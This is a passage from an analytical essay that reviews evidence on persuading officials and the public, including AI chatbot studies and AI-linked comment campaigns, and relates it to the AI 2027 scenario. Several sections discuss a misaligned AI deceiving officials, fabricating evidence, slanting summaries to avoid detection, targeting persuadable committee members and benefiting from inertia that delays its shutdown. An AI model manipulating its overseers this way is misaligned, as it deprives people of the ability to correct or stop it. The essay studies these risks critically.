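One plausible explanation is that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. A councillor who prefers public schools sees that the public school has 107 satisfied parents and looks no further. A colleague who prefers private schools dislikes that first impression, so he or she checks the proportion of satisfied parents at each school and gets the right answer.

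Baekgaard and colleagues think the results more likely reflect biased reading than reasonable updating, because the question asked for a judgement based on the table alone. Reasonable updating is still possible, since a councillor with good grounds for thinking that public schools are better could sensibly doubt a single table that suggests otherwise. The answers also had no consequences, and some councillors may have used the question to state their politics. They might read a real report more carefully before a vote.

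The researchers gave 1,006 members of the Danish public the same survey. Prior views biased the public's answers in the school experiment but not clearly in the road experiment. Overall, the effect of prior views did not differ detectably between councillors and the public. The councillors' experience with complicated figures apparently did not protect them from misreading the figures in the survey.

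In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied the amount of evidence. Councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery or injury, using success rates for one, three or five kinds of treatment. The same provider had the higher rate for every treatment, so each extra set of figures should have made the answer clearer.

Extra rows mainly helped councillors who already liked the correct answer. When the private provider was better, the share of the strongest supporters of private provision who said so rose from 77% with one row to 92% with five. Among the strongest supporters of public provision, the share fell from about 49% to about 42%, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two sides grew from 28 points to 50. The gap widened similarly when the public provider was better, but that change could be due to chance.

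AI outdid human persuaders in the British experiments mainly by offering more information, but these results suggest that this may work less well on officials who have taken a side. Vivalt and Coville found that more detail did help on a neutral question about temperature. Officials and researchers who saw a full set of statistics moved further toward the evidence than those who saw only a single estimate, by roughly a tenth of the distance. The political and neutral questions differed in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

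A chatbot might also do better than a table with the same facts, because it could ask a councillor who misread the figures how he reached his answer and take him through the proportions. Baekgaard and colleagues did not test this kind of correction, by a person or a machine.

This kind of bias is useful to an AI trying to keep a committee's agreement. Councillors became better at recognising evidence for their side as they received more of it, so a steady flow of favourable reports could strengthen supporters' views even if it converted nobody. The bias would be much less useful to a researcher trying to convince the same committee that it had made a mistake.

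### A briefing that changed policy

A persuader needs officials to act on their beliefs. Vivalt and Coville tested this with a small decision. They showed 308 of their participants real results on cash payments and school meals, then asked them to divide a sum of money between those two programmes and further research. The researchers would pick one participant by lottery and carry out that person's choice.

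Participants gave cash payments an average of 36% of the money. Those who saw results for cash payments that were 1 percentage point better on average gave them 7.1 percentage points more than the others did, with an interval of about 3 to 11 points. Those who saw less precise results gave them 8.4 points less. Participants therefore took uncertainty into account when they had to spend money, but Vivalt and Coville estimate that they would have cut the share by 14.5 points if they had read the confidence intervals correctly.

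Moving money between programmes was easy because participants had nobody else to convince and no existing programme to cancel. Hjort and colleagues tested a decision that needed more work. They ran the experiment at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, held by Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that trains and represents local governments. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes.

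A Brazilian instructor explained the research findings to the mayors. In a trial in Peru, for instance, a simple reminder raised payment by 10%, and a version saying that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The instructor also showed an example letter and listed the features that made letters effective, such as stating the deadline and mentioning fines. The mayors went home with a short printed summary.

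Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 32% were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 21 points, so the session probably had some effect, but it could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate.

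Only 38% of the invited mayors attended the briefing, and those who came may have been keener on tax reform anyway. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, with all the others. Being invited had an effect of only about 4 points. Attributing that whole difference to the mayors who attended gives the 10-point figure, which estimates the effect of hearing the briefing.

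The estimate was the same, though less precise, when it was based only on answers from the municipalities' tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to claim a policy had been adopted just to please the researchers. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely as others to attend, and there was no clear sign that they were less likely to adopt the letters, so hope of winning votes doesn't seem to explain the result.

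The session changed beliefs less than its effect on policy might suggest. The instructor had told mayors that reminders raise tax payments by about 12%. More than a year later, estimates in the comparison group differed from that figure by 7 points on average, and attending the session narrowed the gap by only 1.4 points.

Perhaps the mayors' beliefs were more accurate when they made the decision and became less accurate later, but nobody measured this. Or the briefing may have worked partly in other ways, such as by bringing the letters to mayors' attention and giving them a model to copy. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have had the same effect. If so, the session combined research with the kind of help lobbyists give friendly legislators.

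### Why cities ignore results they know about

Brazilian mayors acted on research from other countries, but American cities often failed to act on their own. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office. The team helps governments test "nudges", small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One city, for example, tried a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines.

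Conditions strongly favored using the results. City staff helped design each message, lawyers and managers approved it, and the team chose only changes that the city could afford to keep. The team then presented the results to the city in a plain-language report. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked years later, staff who said they remembered a result were right in 14 of 15 cases.

But the cities kept using the tested message after only 27% of the trials. How well the message had worked seemed to make little difference to whether they kept it.

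| Feature of the trial | Share of trials after which the city adopted the message |
|---|---|
| Effect clearly positive | 30% |
| Effect positive, but possibly due to chance | 25% |
| Effect negative | 25% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| City's contact person still employed there | 33% |
| Contact person had left | 19% |
| Message changed an existing letter or email | 67% |
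| Message was new | 12% |

Cities may prefer effective messages more strongly than these figures suggest. With about 24 trials in each third, the difference in adoption rates between the trials with the largest and smallest effects has an interval of very roughly −4 to 46 points. Still, good results were far from enough to ensure adoption, since cities dropped most of the successful messages too.

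The difference between existing and new messages is much clearer. Cities adopted the tested version in 14 of 21 trials that changed a message they already sent, but in only 6 of 52 trials that introduced a new one. The gap is 55 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 28 to 82, and it was no smaller after the researchers controlled for other features of the trials.

DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar gap for online messages, which cost almost nothing, so the fact that cities have already budgeted postage for their regular letters probably doesn't explain it. The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, so it wasn't simply due to well-run cities sending more letters. Some unmeasured difference could still explain it, such as officials caring more about the subjects they already wrote to people about.

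The researchers think the main cause is organisational inertia. A department that already sends a monthly letter can adopt a better version by replacing some text, but one without such a letter has to decide to send one, find the staff and set up a routine. Cities that failed to adopt a new message had stopped sending any message, rather than choosing a rival version.

DellaVigna and colleagues asked researchers and nudge-team staff to predict the results. The forecasters came close on the overall adoption rate, predicting 32%, but they underestimated the advantage of existing messages, which they put at 11 percentage points, and overestimated the importance of strong evidence.

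City officials had a better idea of why cities didn't adopt messages that had worked in trials. The researchers surveyed staff responsible for 25 trials where this had happened, along with 45 other city policymakers. Both groups said it would help if decision-makers made the change a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful of seven options.

If the cities had adopted every effective message, they would have improved the outcomes they cared about, such as the share of people paying a bill, by an average of 2.7 percentage points instead of 0.9.

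Inertia may also have affected the Brazilian mayors. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the briefing was more persuasive in municipalities already sending taxpayers some message, although they say another model could also explain the pattern. If inertia is the explanation, a briefing would be most effective where it asks for a small change to something officials already do.

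Persuading an official and getting a decision are therefore different tasks, and an AI could help with either. An AI adviser that also writes the letters, schedules them and reports the results would remove much of the work that stopped American cities from acting. It would still have to persuade the mayor that the change is important.

Inertia could also protect Agent-5. The company would need other ways of doing its work before it could halt the system, so committee members could come to believe that Agent-5 is dangerous and still put off acting.

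### When officials can be moved

Officials and experts are easiest to persuade when their prior beliefs are weak. Hardly anyone has long experience of judging whether an advanced AI system is trustworthy, so officials ought to be uncertain and respond strongly to new evidence, but in practice they may not. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's survey were confident about programmes they didn't know well, and critics of an AI system might likewise face officials who are confident on very little evidence.

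Trust in the source probably matters too, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence of how much. The Brazilian mayors heard from their own association, together with researchers from Columbia and Harvard. Hjort and colleagues say a think tank or the media might have had a different reception, but they did not vary the source. The research on lobbying tested this more directly by comparing a caucus staffer with an outside lobbyist, but the result was imprecise. Trust isn't enough, since the American cities had worked closely with the team that reported the results and still let most of the messages lapse.

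The actions also have to be inexpensive and easy to take. Hjort and colleagues chose a reminder letter partly because it costs little, angers few people, and is easy to cancel if it fails. They leave open whether information would have the same effect on expensive or difficult policies. Shutting down a company's most valuable AI system is expensive, and running it for another month looks inexpensive at the time, even if it causes losses later.

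None of these experiments included an organised opponent who might have argued that the Brazilian reminder letters were a waste of money or given the Danish councillors competing figures. The Danish results show that officials' own loyalties can keep them from accepting unwelcome evidence even without an opponent. An opponent could give them more reasons to reject the evidence, but one who was right could also correct their misreading of it.

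Accountability might make officials more careful than they were in these surveys. Baekgaard and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less of several kinds of bias when they had to account for their judgements. However, most of the participants were students and ordinary citizens, and a politician may answer to people who share his bias. A committee member who expects to explain his vote to a cautious public has a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but if he expects to explain it to shareholders, he may scrutinize only the evidence for stopping.

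Company executives are the least certain case, because none of these researchers tested them. Executives could resemble the mayors, who have personal authority and can act on a briefing without winning a vote. But the leaders of an AI company have built careers and fortunes on their system, while a mayor has no such stake in whether tax reminders work in Peru. When deciding whether to keep running the system, executives are probably closer to the Danish councillors who saw the labelled table.

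## Longer contact and recorded uses

The Brazilian mayors heard one 45-minute briefing, and participants in the British chatbot experiments had conversations of about 15 minutes. In the scenario AI 2027, officials consult Agent-5 for hours a day over many months. If influence builds up with that much contact, experiments with a single conversation greatly understate what an AI adviser could do.

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants months later and found that the effect of one conversation had mostly worn off. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that one conversation with a chatbot that contradicted people's expectations about political parties reduced polarisation only temporarily. The researchers expect that lasting change would take repeated conversations, which they did not test.

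### How much repetition could add

Suppose each conversation with an AI adviser moves an official's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any change survives until the following month, about the share that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found. If they talk once a month, the total change after each conversation is 10 points, then 14, then 15.6. It levels off just below 17, when the official loses as much between conversations as each one adds. In general:

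eventual change = effect of each conversation ÷ (1 − share that survives until the next one)

This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. If later conversations add only 5 points, because the official has already heard the best arguments, the total goes from 10 to 9 to 8.6 and settles a little above 8. Repetition would then maintain most of the first effect without increasing it. Daily contact leaves less time for the effect to fade, but the adviser also runs out of new arguments sooner.

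So a lot depends on how much later conversations add. Nobody appears to have measured this using an AI that argues the same side every time and a comparison group that hears no argument. Several studies lasting three or four weeks come fairly close.

### Four weekly conversations

In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a model from the French company Mistral. The Talk2AI project randomly assigned each person a model and gave them one topic for all four weeks: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Participants began by writing at least 50 words on the topic, and each side sent ten messages per conversation.

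In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants rated from 1 to 100 after every conversation how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Ratings typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next, and people who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. Yet many participants said the conversations had changed their opinion a fair amount.

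These answers are hard to reconcile. In one published example, a participant is 100% convinced of the initial arguments but gives the conversation a 50 for changing their opinion. Carrillo and colleagues think the second rating measures a feeling of having been influenced, which can occur without a lasting change of belief. Some participants may also have paid little attention. The participant in the example wrote a reflection on climate change that reads like an encyclopaedia entry, with bullet points.

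People who already trusted language models reported more opinion change, as did more agreeable and extraverted people. In one analysis, the measured features of the people and their conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and other persistent differences between people explained another 38%. Some people may be much easier to influence than others, but differences in how people use rating scales could produce the same pattern.

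The paper's title claims more than the design can support. There was no comparison group without AI, so nobody knows how the ratings would have changed without it. The models also had no side to argue. Hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and stay on the topic, according to *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset. Someone who began by writing that carbon dioxide warms the planet, as one participant did, might be told that the argument had a gap but had little reason to abandon the conclusion. The platform also encouraged participants to challenge the AI, for instance by asking whether it was sure.

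Many people also dropped out. Of the 2,644 who registered, 814 finished all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. Those who stayed may have liked talking with AI more than those who left, which would make AI look more persuasive than it is.

Talk2AI suggests that regular conversation with an AI does not weaken people's convictions when the AI isn't trying to change them. It provides little evidence about AI advisers that are trying to persuade.

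### Trust, attachment and beliefs about AI

Other long studies measured how people come to feel about an AI they use regularly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of a freely available model to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Some participants discussed personal matters and others debated British policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

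In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. They found the two equally helpful throughout the month.

Attachment followed a different pattern. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, even though they felt less and less understood. Most of the rise came from a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation.

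After the month, people who had talked with the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious than those who had talked with the cold ones. In the single-conversation trial the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The warm versions simulated emotions and claimed experiences of their own, so their users saw every day how a conscious AI might talk.

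This is the best available sign that repeated conversations have more effect than one. But the people who had one conversation answered the question a month later, while those who had several had talked with the AI much more recently. A single conversation might have had a similar effect that faded before anyone measured it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, though both groups came from the same pool.

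In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the effect appeared early and then stayed about the same size. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the flattering one became more willing to ask it for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. This shift seemed to come from feeling understood rather than from becoming more certain of their views. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on 28 days of ChatGPT conversations, likewise found that preferences shifted, even among people who had not chosen AI support.

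*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people's sense of an AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on sustained use than on personalisation. Kirk and colleagues gave some models access to earlier conversations, which participants clearly noticed, but it made little difference to most outcomes. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions tried an unfamiliar, generic chatbot, and by the third week they saw it much as they saw their own companions. Officials who aren't drawn to AI companions might take longer to warm to a new system.

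An adviser's influence probably depends more on usefulness than on charm, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of helpfulness held steady while charm faded. Steady helpfulness would be enough to keep an official coming back. It is not known whether the official's policy views would then shift a little further each month.

### The Southern California air board

Recorded uses outside experiments raise three separate questions: whether someone tried to persuade decision-makers, whether the attempt got their attention, and whether it changed what they decided. News reports can often show whether someone tried, but seldom whether the attempt changed a decision.

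In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Most agenda items get a handful of comments, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the rules drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns.

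Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the local gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI had not written them, though clients were using the company's AI writing tool in other campaigns. Government Technology's reprint of the original story, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, still contains the claim that AI wrote them. Clevinger's denial doesn't settle the matter, because he has an interest in denying it and cited confidentiality when asked how the emails were produced.

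The evidence of false identities is stronger but still thin. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that agency staff contacted 172 people named as senders and got five answers. Two people confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it, though Clevinger suggested that those three had forgotten. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) correctly describes the three as a majority of those who responded. But even if the five were typical, the share of emails that were unauthorised could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

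Staff also noticed that several emails came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. By mid-March 2026, no formal investigation had begun.

The emails got the agency's attention, partly by arousing suspicion, but their effect on the vote is much harder to establish. Klink, who sells such campaigns, said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but they could not know how it would have voted without the emails.

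Board members had many other reasons to vote no. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes a coalition including SoCalGas that persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. More than 200 people testified for or against them, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board adopted them. Members talked about the cost to households, an argument they could have heard from any of the opponents. After the vote, the board agreed 7–4 to consider weaker rules, so it had not dropped the idea altogether.

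The vote was so close that one opponent switching sides would have produced a tie. Even a small influence from the emails could therefore have decided it, but so could the lawsuit threat or the cities' letters. The emails may have mattered mostly alongside these, by making opposition from businesses and city governments look like opposition from residents.

Officials elsewhere have received suspicious emails too. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and through those replies learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails, according to Takemura. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents denied sending comments that a campaign had submitted in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. Here too, it is unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments.

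Such campaigns don't need AI. New York's attorney general found that broadband companies had funded the organised campaign that flooded the 2017 net neutrality consultation with comments, using real people's names without their consent. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the rules that December in a party-line vote, but its chairman had announced the plan before most of the comments arrived, so they probably didn't change the outcome. Even if AI words every message differently, an agency can still ask the supposed senders whether they wrote, although this may reveal little, as the five answers the air district received show.

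### AI-written mail to British offices

In Britain, most of the AI-written mail that officials complain about comes from individuals with a case of their own, such as a missed bin collection or a parking fine. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that the typical complaint to a council has grown from two pages to about 20, according to Media Drum World's account of a late 2026 Guardian report. The longest she knows of ran to 200 pages. A union representative for MPs' staff says casework has at least doubled in offices that keep their own figures.

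Most of these figures are estimates from people who feel overworked. Councils recognise AI by a letter's length, bullet points and stock phrases, so they would miss a short, plain letter written by AI and might mistake a long-winded person's letter for AI writing. One of the few exact counts, also reported by UA.News, shows a modest rise. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak two years earlier, though each request may take longer to answer.

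The writers do get access, because public bodies are legally required to respond. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees these requests, has told authorities to treat AI-drafted requests like any others. But the reported figures don't show whether AI-written complaints succeed more often, and a 20-page letter in which the writer never says what they want may do worse than a short one.

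The office of Labour MP Graeme Downie stopped answering organised campaigns because its staff were exhausted, were working beyond their contracted hours and wanted to concentrate on individual cases. A constituent who sincerely supports such a campaign now gets no reply, whether or not it involved AI. Some councils are considering AI tools to summarise long letters, and officials might then read only the summary.

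### Impersonating people whom officials trust

Another way to reach officials is to pose as someone whose messages they already answer. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors tried to build rapport with the targets and then get into their personal accounts.

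That July, a State Department cable reported that an impostor had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The impostor seems to have wanted to obtain information or gain access to accounts. American officials described the approaches as unsuccessful, and no policy decision is known to have changed because of them.

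These attempts relied more on the access that comes with someone else's name than on persuasive skill. A Secretary of State's name should gain access to many more people than the word "donor" did in CREDO Action's experiment. But one call to the real person ends the deception, a risk that doesn't apply to an AI adviser that officials knowingly consult.

An AI can also press an individual without using someone else's name. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressed a software maintainer, who refused.

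### Texting voters

Campaigns aimed at voters provide better figures on reach. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which texts voters for campaigns, says the firm had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages.

Those are the firm's own figures. The share of people who talked with the chatbot could be higher than they suggest, because some voters probably received several messages. If the message total also includes the chatbot's replies, 25,000 conversations with ten replies each would account for a tenth of it.

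Santalucia also says that 5–10% of people respond to the texts, and that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more messages. If each of the 2.5 million messages had gone to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have responded, and 12,500 to 50,000 of them would have had long exchanges. He is therefore probably counting only the longer exchanges as conversations. Many of the other responses may have been brief, and some may only have asked the campaign to stop.

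Chen and colleagues' advertisements for a chatbot drew a similarly small share of people into conversation. CiviClick claims to have done better in California, with more than 20,000 emails from an audience of over half a million, or about 4%. But sending a prepared email takes much less effort than holding a conversation, and some of the supposed senders deny sending one.

Vector Political's figures don't show whether anyone voted differently. The people who kept talking chose to, and many may have supported the candidate already. The conversations could still help get supporters to vote, since AI was good at getting sympathisers to sign petitions in the British experiments.

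According to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, a human almost always writes the first message and the AI takes over once the voter answers. A more persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't help campaigns persuade the many people who never reply. Better technology could lead even fewer people to reply if it encourages campaigns to send more texts. Jessica Alter, who runs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

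## Which kind AI amplifies more: a calculation and the dispute

About one in a hundred messages from a political texting firm leads to a conversation, while an official's AI adviser talks with the same person every day. Simple arithmetic shows how much difference a more persuasive AI would make in each case.

### The arithmetic for a public

For a large public, the average change in opinion is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them:

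average shift = reach × effect

In the British policy experiments, AI initially shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points among the people whom the researchers later recontacted, and 1.9 points of that shift remained 5 to 10 months later. The table applies those effects to a campaign that gets 1% of the public to talk with its chatbot and to one that gets 30%.

| Reach | Average shift immediately (pp) | Average shift months later (pp) |
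|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The 30% figure is generous, because advertisements and text messages have achieved far less. To reach it, a campaign would probably need to control a chatbot or news feed that people already use. The results are also changes in average agreement, not votes.

Doubling the chatbot's effect at 1% reach would raise the immediate shift only to 0.26 points, far less than extra reach could add.

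### The arithmetic for a committee

Now take a committee of ten that has voted 6–4 against running an AI system, as in AI 2027's alternative ending. To reverse the vote, a persuader has to change the minds of two of the six opponents, since one convert would only produce a tie. Suppose each opponent has the same chance, p, of changing sides, regardless of what the others do, and that the four supporters stay put. The persuader's chance of success is:

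chance = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵

The two subtracted terms are the chance that nobody changes sides and the chance that exactly one person does.

| Chance that each opponent changes sides | At least two of six change | All six change | At least two change, if members move only together | At least two change and an official with a veto also agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | under 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
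| 30% | 58% | under 0.1% | 30% | 17% |
| 48% | 87% | about 1% | 48% | 42% |

No study gives these probabilities for officials. The highest, 48%, is the share of people who first opposed a British policy but supported it after talking with AI. Those people only had to change a private rating. The last column assumes that the official with the veto is as persuadable as each committee member and decides independently.

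At a 30% success rate with each member, the persuader fails with most members but still wins more often than not, because converting any two is enough. Winning over all six is far harder, so requiring unanimity to restart the system would protect it much better than a majority vote.

The 58% depends heavily on members deciding separately. Committee members listen to one another, and if all six always decided the same way, the chance would fall to 30%. A weak persuader, with a 5% chance per member, would do slightly better if all six decided the same way, succeeding 5% of the time rather than about 3%.

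An average can also be misleading. If two of the six opponents each had a 90% chance of changing sides and the other four had no chance, the average would still be 30%, but the persuader would succeed 81% of the time. Knowing which two members to approach could therefore help more than arguing better.

The 58% chance of a majority assumes that nobody argues for the other side. If an equally good persuader works on the four supporters, giving each a 30% chance of defecting, that chance drops to 26%.

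In AI 2027's main story, most of the committee starts on the AI's side. Suppose the committee has voted 6–4 to keep the system running, a tie leaves the decision in place, and critics have a 30% chance of winning over each of the six supporters. The decision then survives 42% of the time. If the AI controls enough of the evidence to halve that chance to 15%, the decision survives 78% of the time, even though the AI hasn't converted anyone.

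These figures also allow a rough comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders. In the British experiments, between 24% and 34% of opponents supported the policy after talking with a human persuader. By the formula, a human would then have a 44% to 66% chance of reversing the committee's vote, compared with 87% for AI. With the public, AI's immediate effect was about 1.8 times that of the human persuaders. In both cases, replacing a skilled human with AI at most roughly doubles the result, so any larger advantage has to come from something other than skill.

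### What AI adds besides skill

For mass persuasion, AI mainly adds volume. A campaign could never hire enough canvassers to hold a million long conversations, but it can use chatbots to hold them if enough people are willing to talk. The added volume helps less with a ten-member committee, because a single lobbyist can already write to every member.

Speed helps in both settings. It lets a chatbot fit more into each conversation with a member of the public, while an official may gain more from getting an answer within minutes of an event, before anyone else has offered one.

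With practice, AI should improve faster at persuading the public than at persuading ministers, because a developer can train a chatbot on thousands of conversations with measured results. Ministers make fewer decisions, which take months and have many causes. An AI could practice on a simulated minister, but this would help only if the simulation reacted as the real minister would, and there are few past decisions to check it against.

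Tailoring could help more with persuading decision-makers than with persuading the public. Personal details added little in the British experiments, but a year of an official's correspondence may reveal to an AI system which colleague he trusts, which embarrassment he fears, and which kind of evidence has changed his mind before.

An adviser can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of changing an opponent's mind, and the adviser tries five times with each of the six. If the attempts were independent, each opponent would have a 41% chance of changing sides, and the chance of winning over at least two would rise from 11% to 78%. That probably overstates the benefit, since an official who has rejected an argument four times is likely to have a reason for rejecting it again.

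Each attempt also risks discovery. If officials recognised 5% of attempts as manipulation, there would be a 79% chance that they noticed at least one of those 30. A member who noticed could warn the other nine, whereas most people who have talked with a campaign's chatbot may never hear that a newspaper has exposed it. This risk gives an AI adviser a reason to make few attempts and to prefer slanted summaries to outright lies.

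Lobbyists struggle to get time with officials, but an AI can get it by being a useful tool. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and said the leading models would soon be on all of the department's networks, including classified ones. The announcement shows that AI is available to many officials, but not how much senior decision-makers rely on it. A system that drafts memos for junior staff has much less influence than Agent-5 has in AI 2027.

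### The case that officials are the easier target

That announcement is one of several examples in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, the LessWrong post that makes a detailed case for worrying that AIs could persuade officials. Its author has run tabletop exercises designed by the creators of AI 2027 and thinks most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be.

The post describes a hypothetical case in which a busy politician's AI tells him that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents email him to demand something the adviser had told him to ignore. The AI has fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, it gives him the worst counterarguments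 available. He has learned to listen to the AI because his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs after he dismissed one of its warnings.

The author claims only that such an AI could convince most people of something slightly outlandish, like the accusation against the adviser, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. Officials have good reason to believe an AI that is right nearly all the time, whether or not it is eloquent, and those who stop to check everything fall behind rivals who don't. An official's staff use the same AI, so their confirmation adds little independent evidence. The official also has to stay alert all the time, while the AI has to succeed only on a few important decisions.

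The blogger Dynomight reached a similar conclusion, according to a footnote in the post. He came to think that people are more persuadable than he had assumed, and that an AI's main advantages would be time and trust. The AI would be everywhere and could be completely honest and candid, everyone else would be using it, and opting out would be painful.

Company executives may be more vulnerable still, since people who run AI companies tend to have got there by expecting AI to go well.

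Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Briefings from inside the legislature seemed to work better than a lobbyist's, and people who talked with an AI every weekday for a month found it as helpful at the end as at the beginning. Officials also sometimes accept false statements from AI without checking them. A commenter on the post points to British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because an AI had made up an earlier visit by the team. The police chief apologised and, according to the commenter, resigned.

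Nobody was trying to deceive the police, so the case shows carelessness about AI output rather than persuasion. The error also came to light. Checking whether a visit happened is much easier than noticing that an accurate summary leaves out the best objection.

The argument's weakest step is from officials finding an AI generally useful to their believing a specific falsehood it tells them. None of the experiments with officials tested whether earning people's trust on routine matters lets an adviser convince them of a damaging lie about a colleague they have known for years. The post also assumes an AI that outperforms humans at every remote job, is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, and faces no precautions. Much of the conclusion follows from these strong assumptions, and we can infer little from it about AI systems that are only somewhat better than human advisers.

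### Biased advisers and deference

In the discussion below the post, one reader expects AIs to be in roughly the same position as technical advisers to governments, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political leanings. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, which causes problems but hasn't destroyed democracy. The reader also expects AI companies to control what their systems tell people about the biggest questions, such as whether those systems are safe.

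Lobbying research supports the comparison. Even the well-connected lobbyists Camp and colleagues studied produced no detectable gain in support. Human advisers with far better access than lobbyists do shape policy, but they compete with one another, and politicians can dismiss them.

The post's author replies that a biased human adviser could influence only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judged for themselves whether to believe him. An AI could advise many of them at once and summarise the documents and conversations they would use to check its advice. The reply seems right about scale, because one system advising a whole committee pushes every member in the same direction, while the different biases of ten advisers would partly cancel out.

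The two disagree less by the end of the exchange. The reader had been thinking of weaker systems and accepts that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to something like Agent-4 or Agent-5 on every question of strategy. But the reader would call this a problem of deference to competence and finds "persuasion" an odd word for it.

The distinction between persuasion and deference affects what researchers should measure. A persuasion experiment records how much someone's opinion changes after hearing an argument. A test of deference would record how often an official approves an AI's recommendation without reading the reasons, or whether he notices one bad recommendation among 50 good ones. If officials had stopped checking its work, an AI that argued no better than an ordinary lobbyist could still determine their decisions.

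Deferring to a competent adviser is often sensible, since an official who overrules a better-informed system will usually make worse decisions. But a good record is evidence of competence and only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that his AI is waiting to mislead him on one crucial matter. Until then, a deceptive AI would behave just like an honest one, so 50 good recommendations should leave his estimate at 5%. If he takes them as proof of loyalty, he will mistakenly trust the AI more, even if it never argued that he should.

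This objection weakens chatbot experiments as evidence for AI 2027 more than it weakens the scenario itself, because most of Agent-5's influence in the story comes from people deferring to it.

### Adaptation, luck and talent

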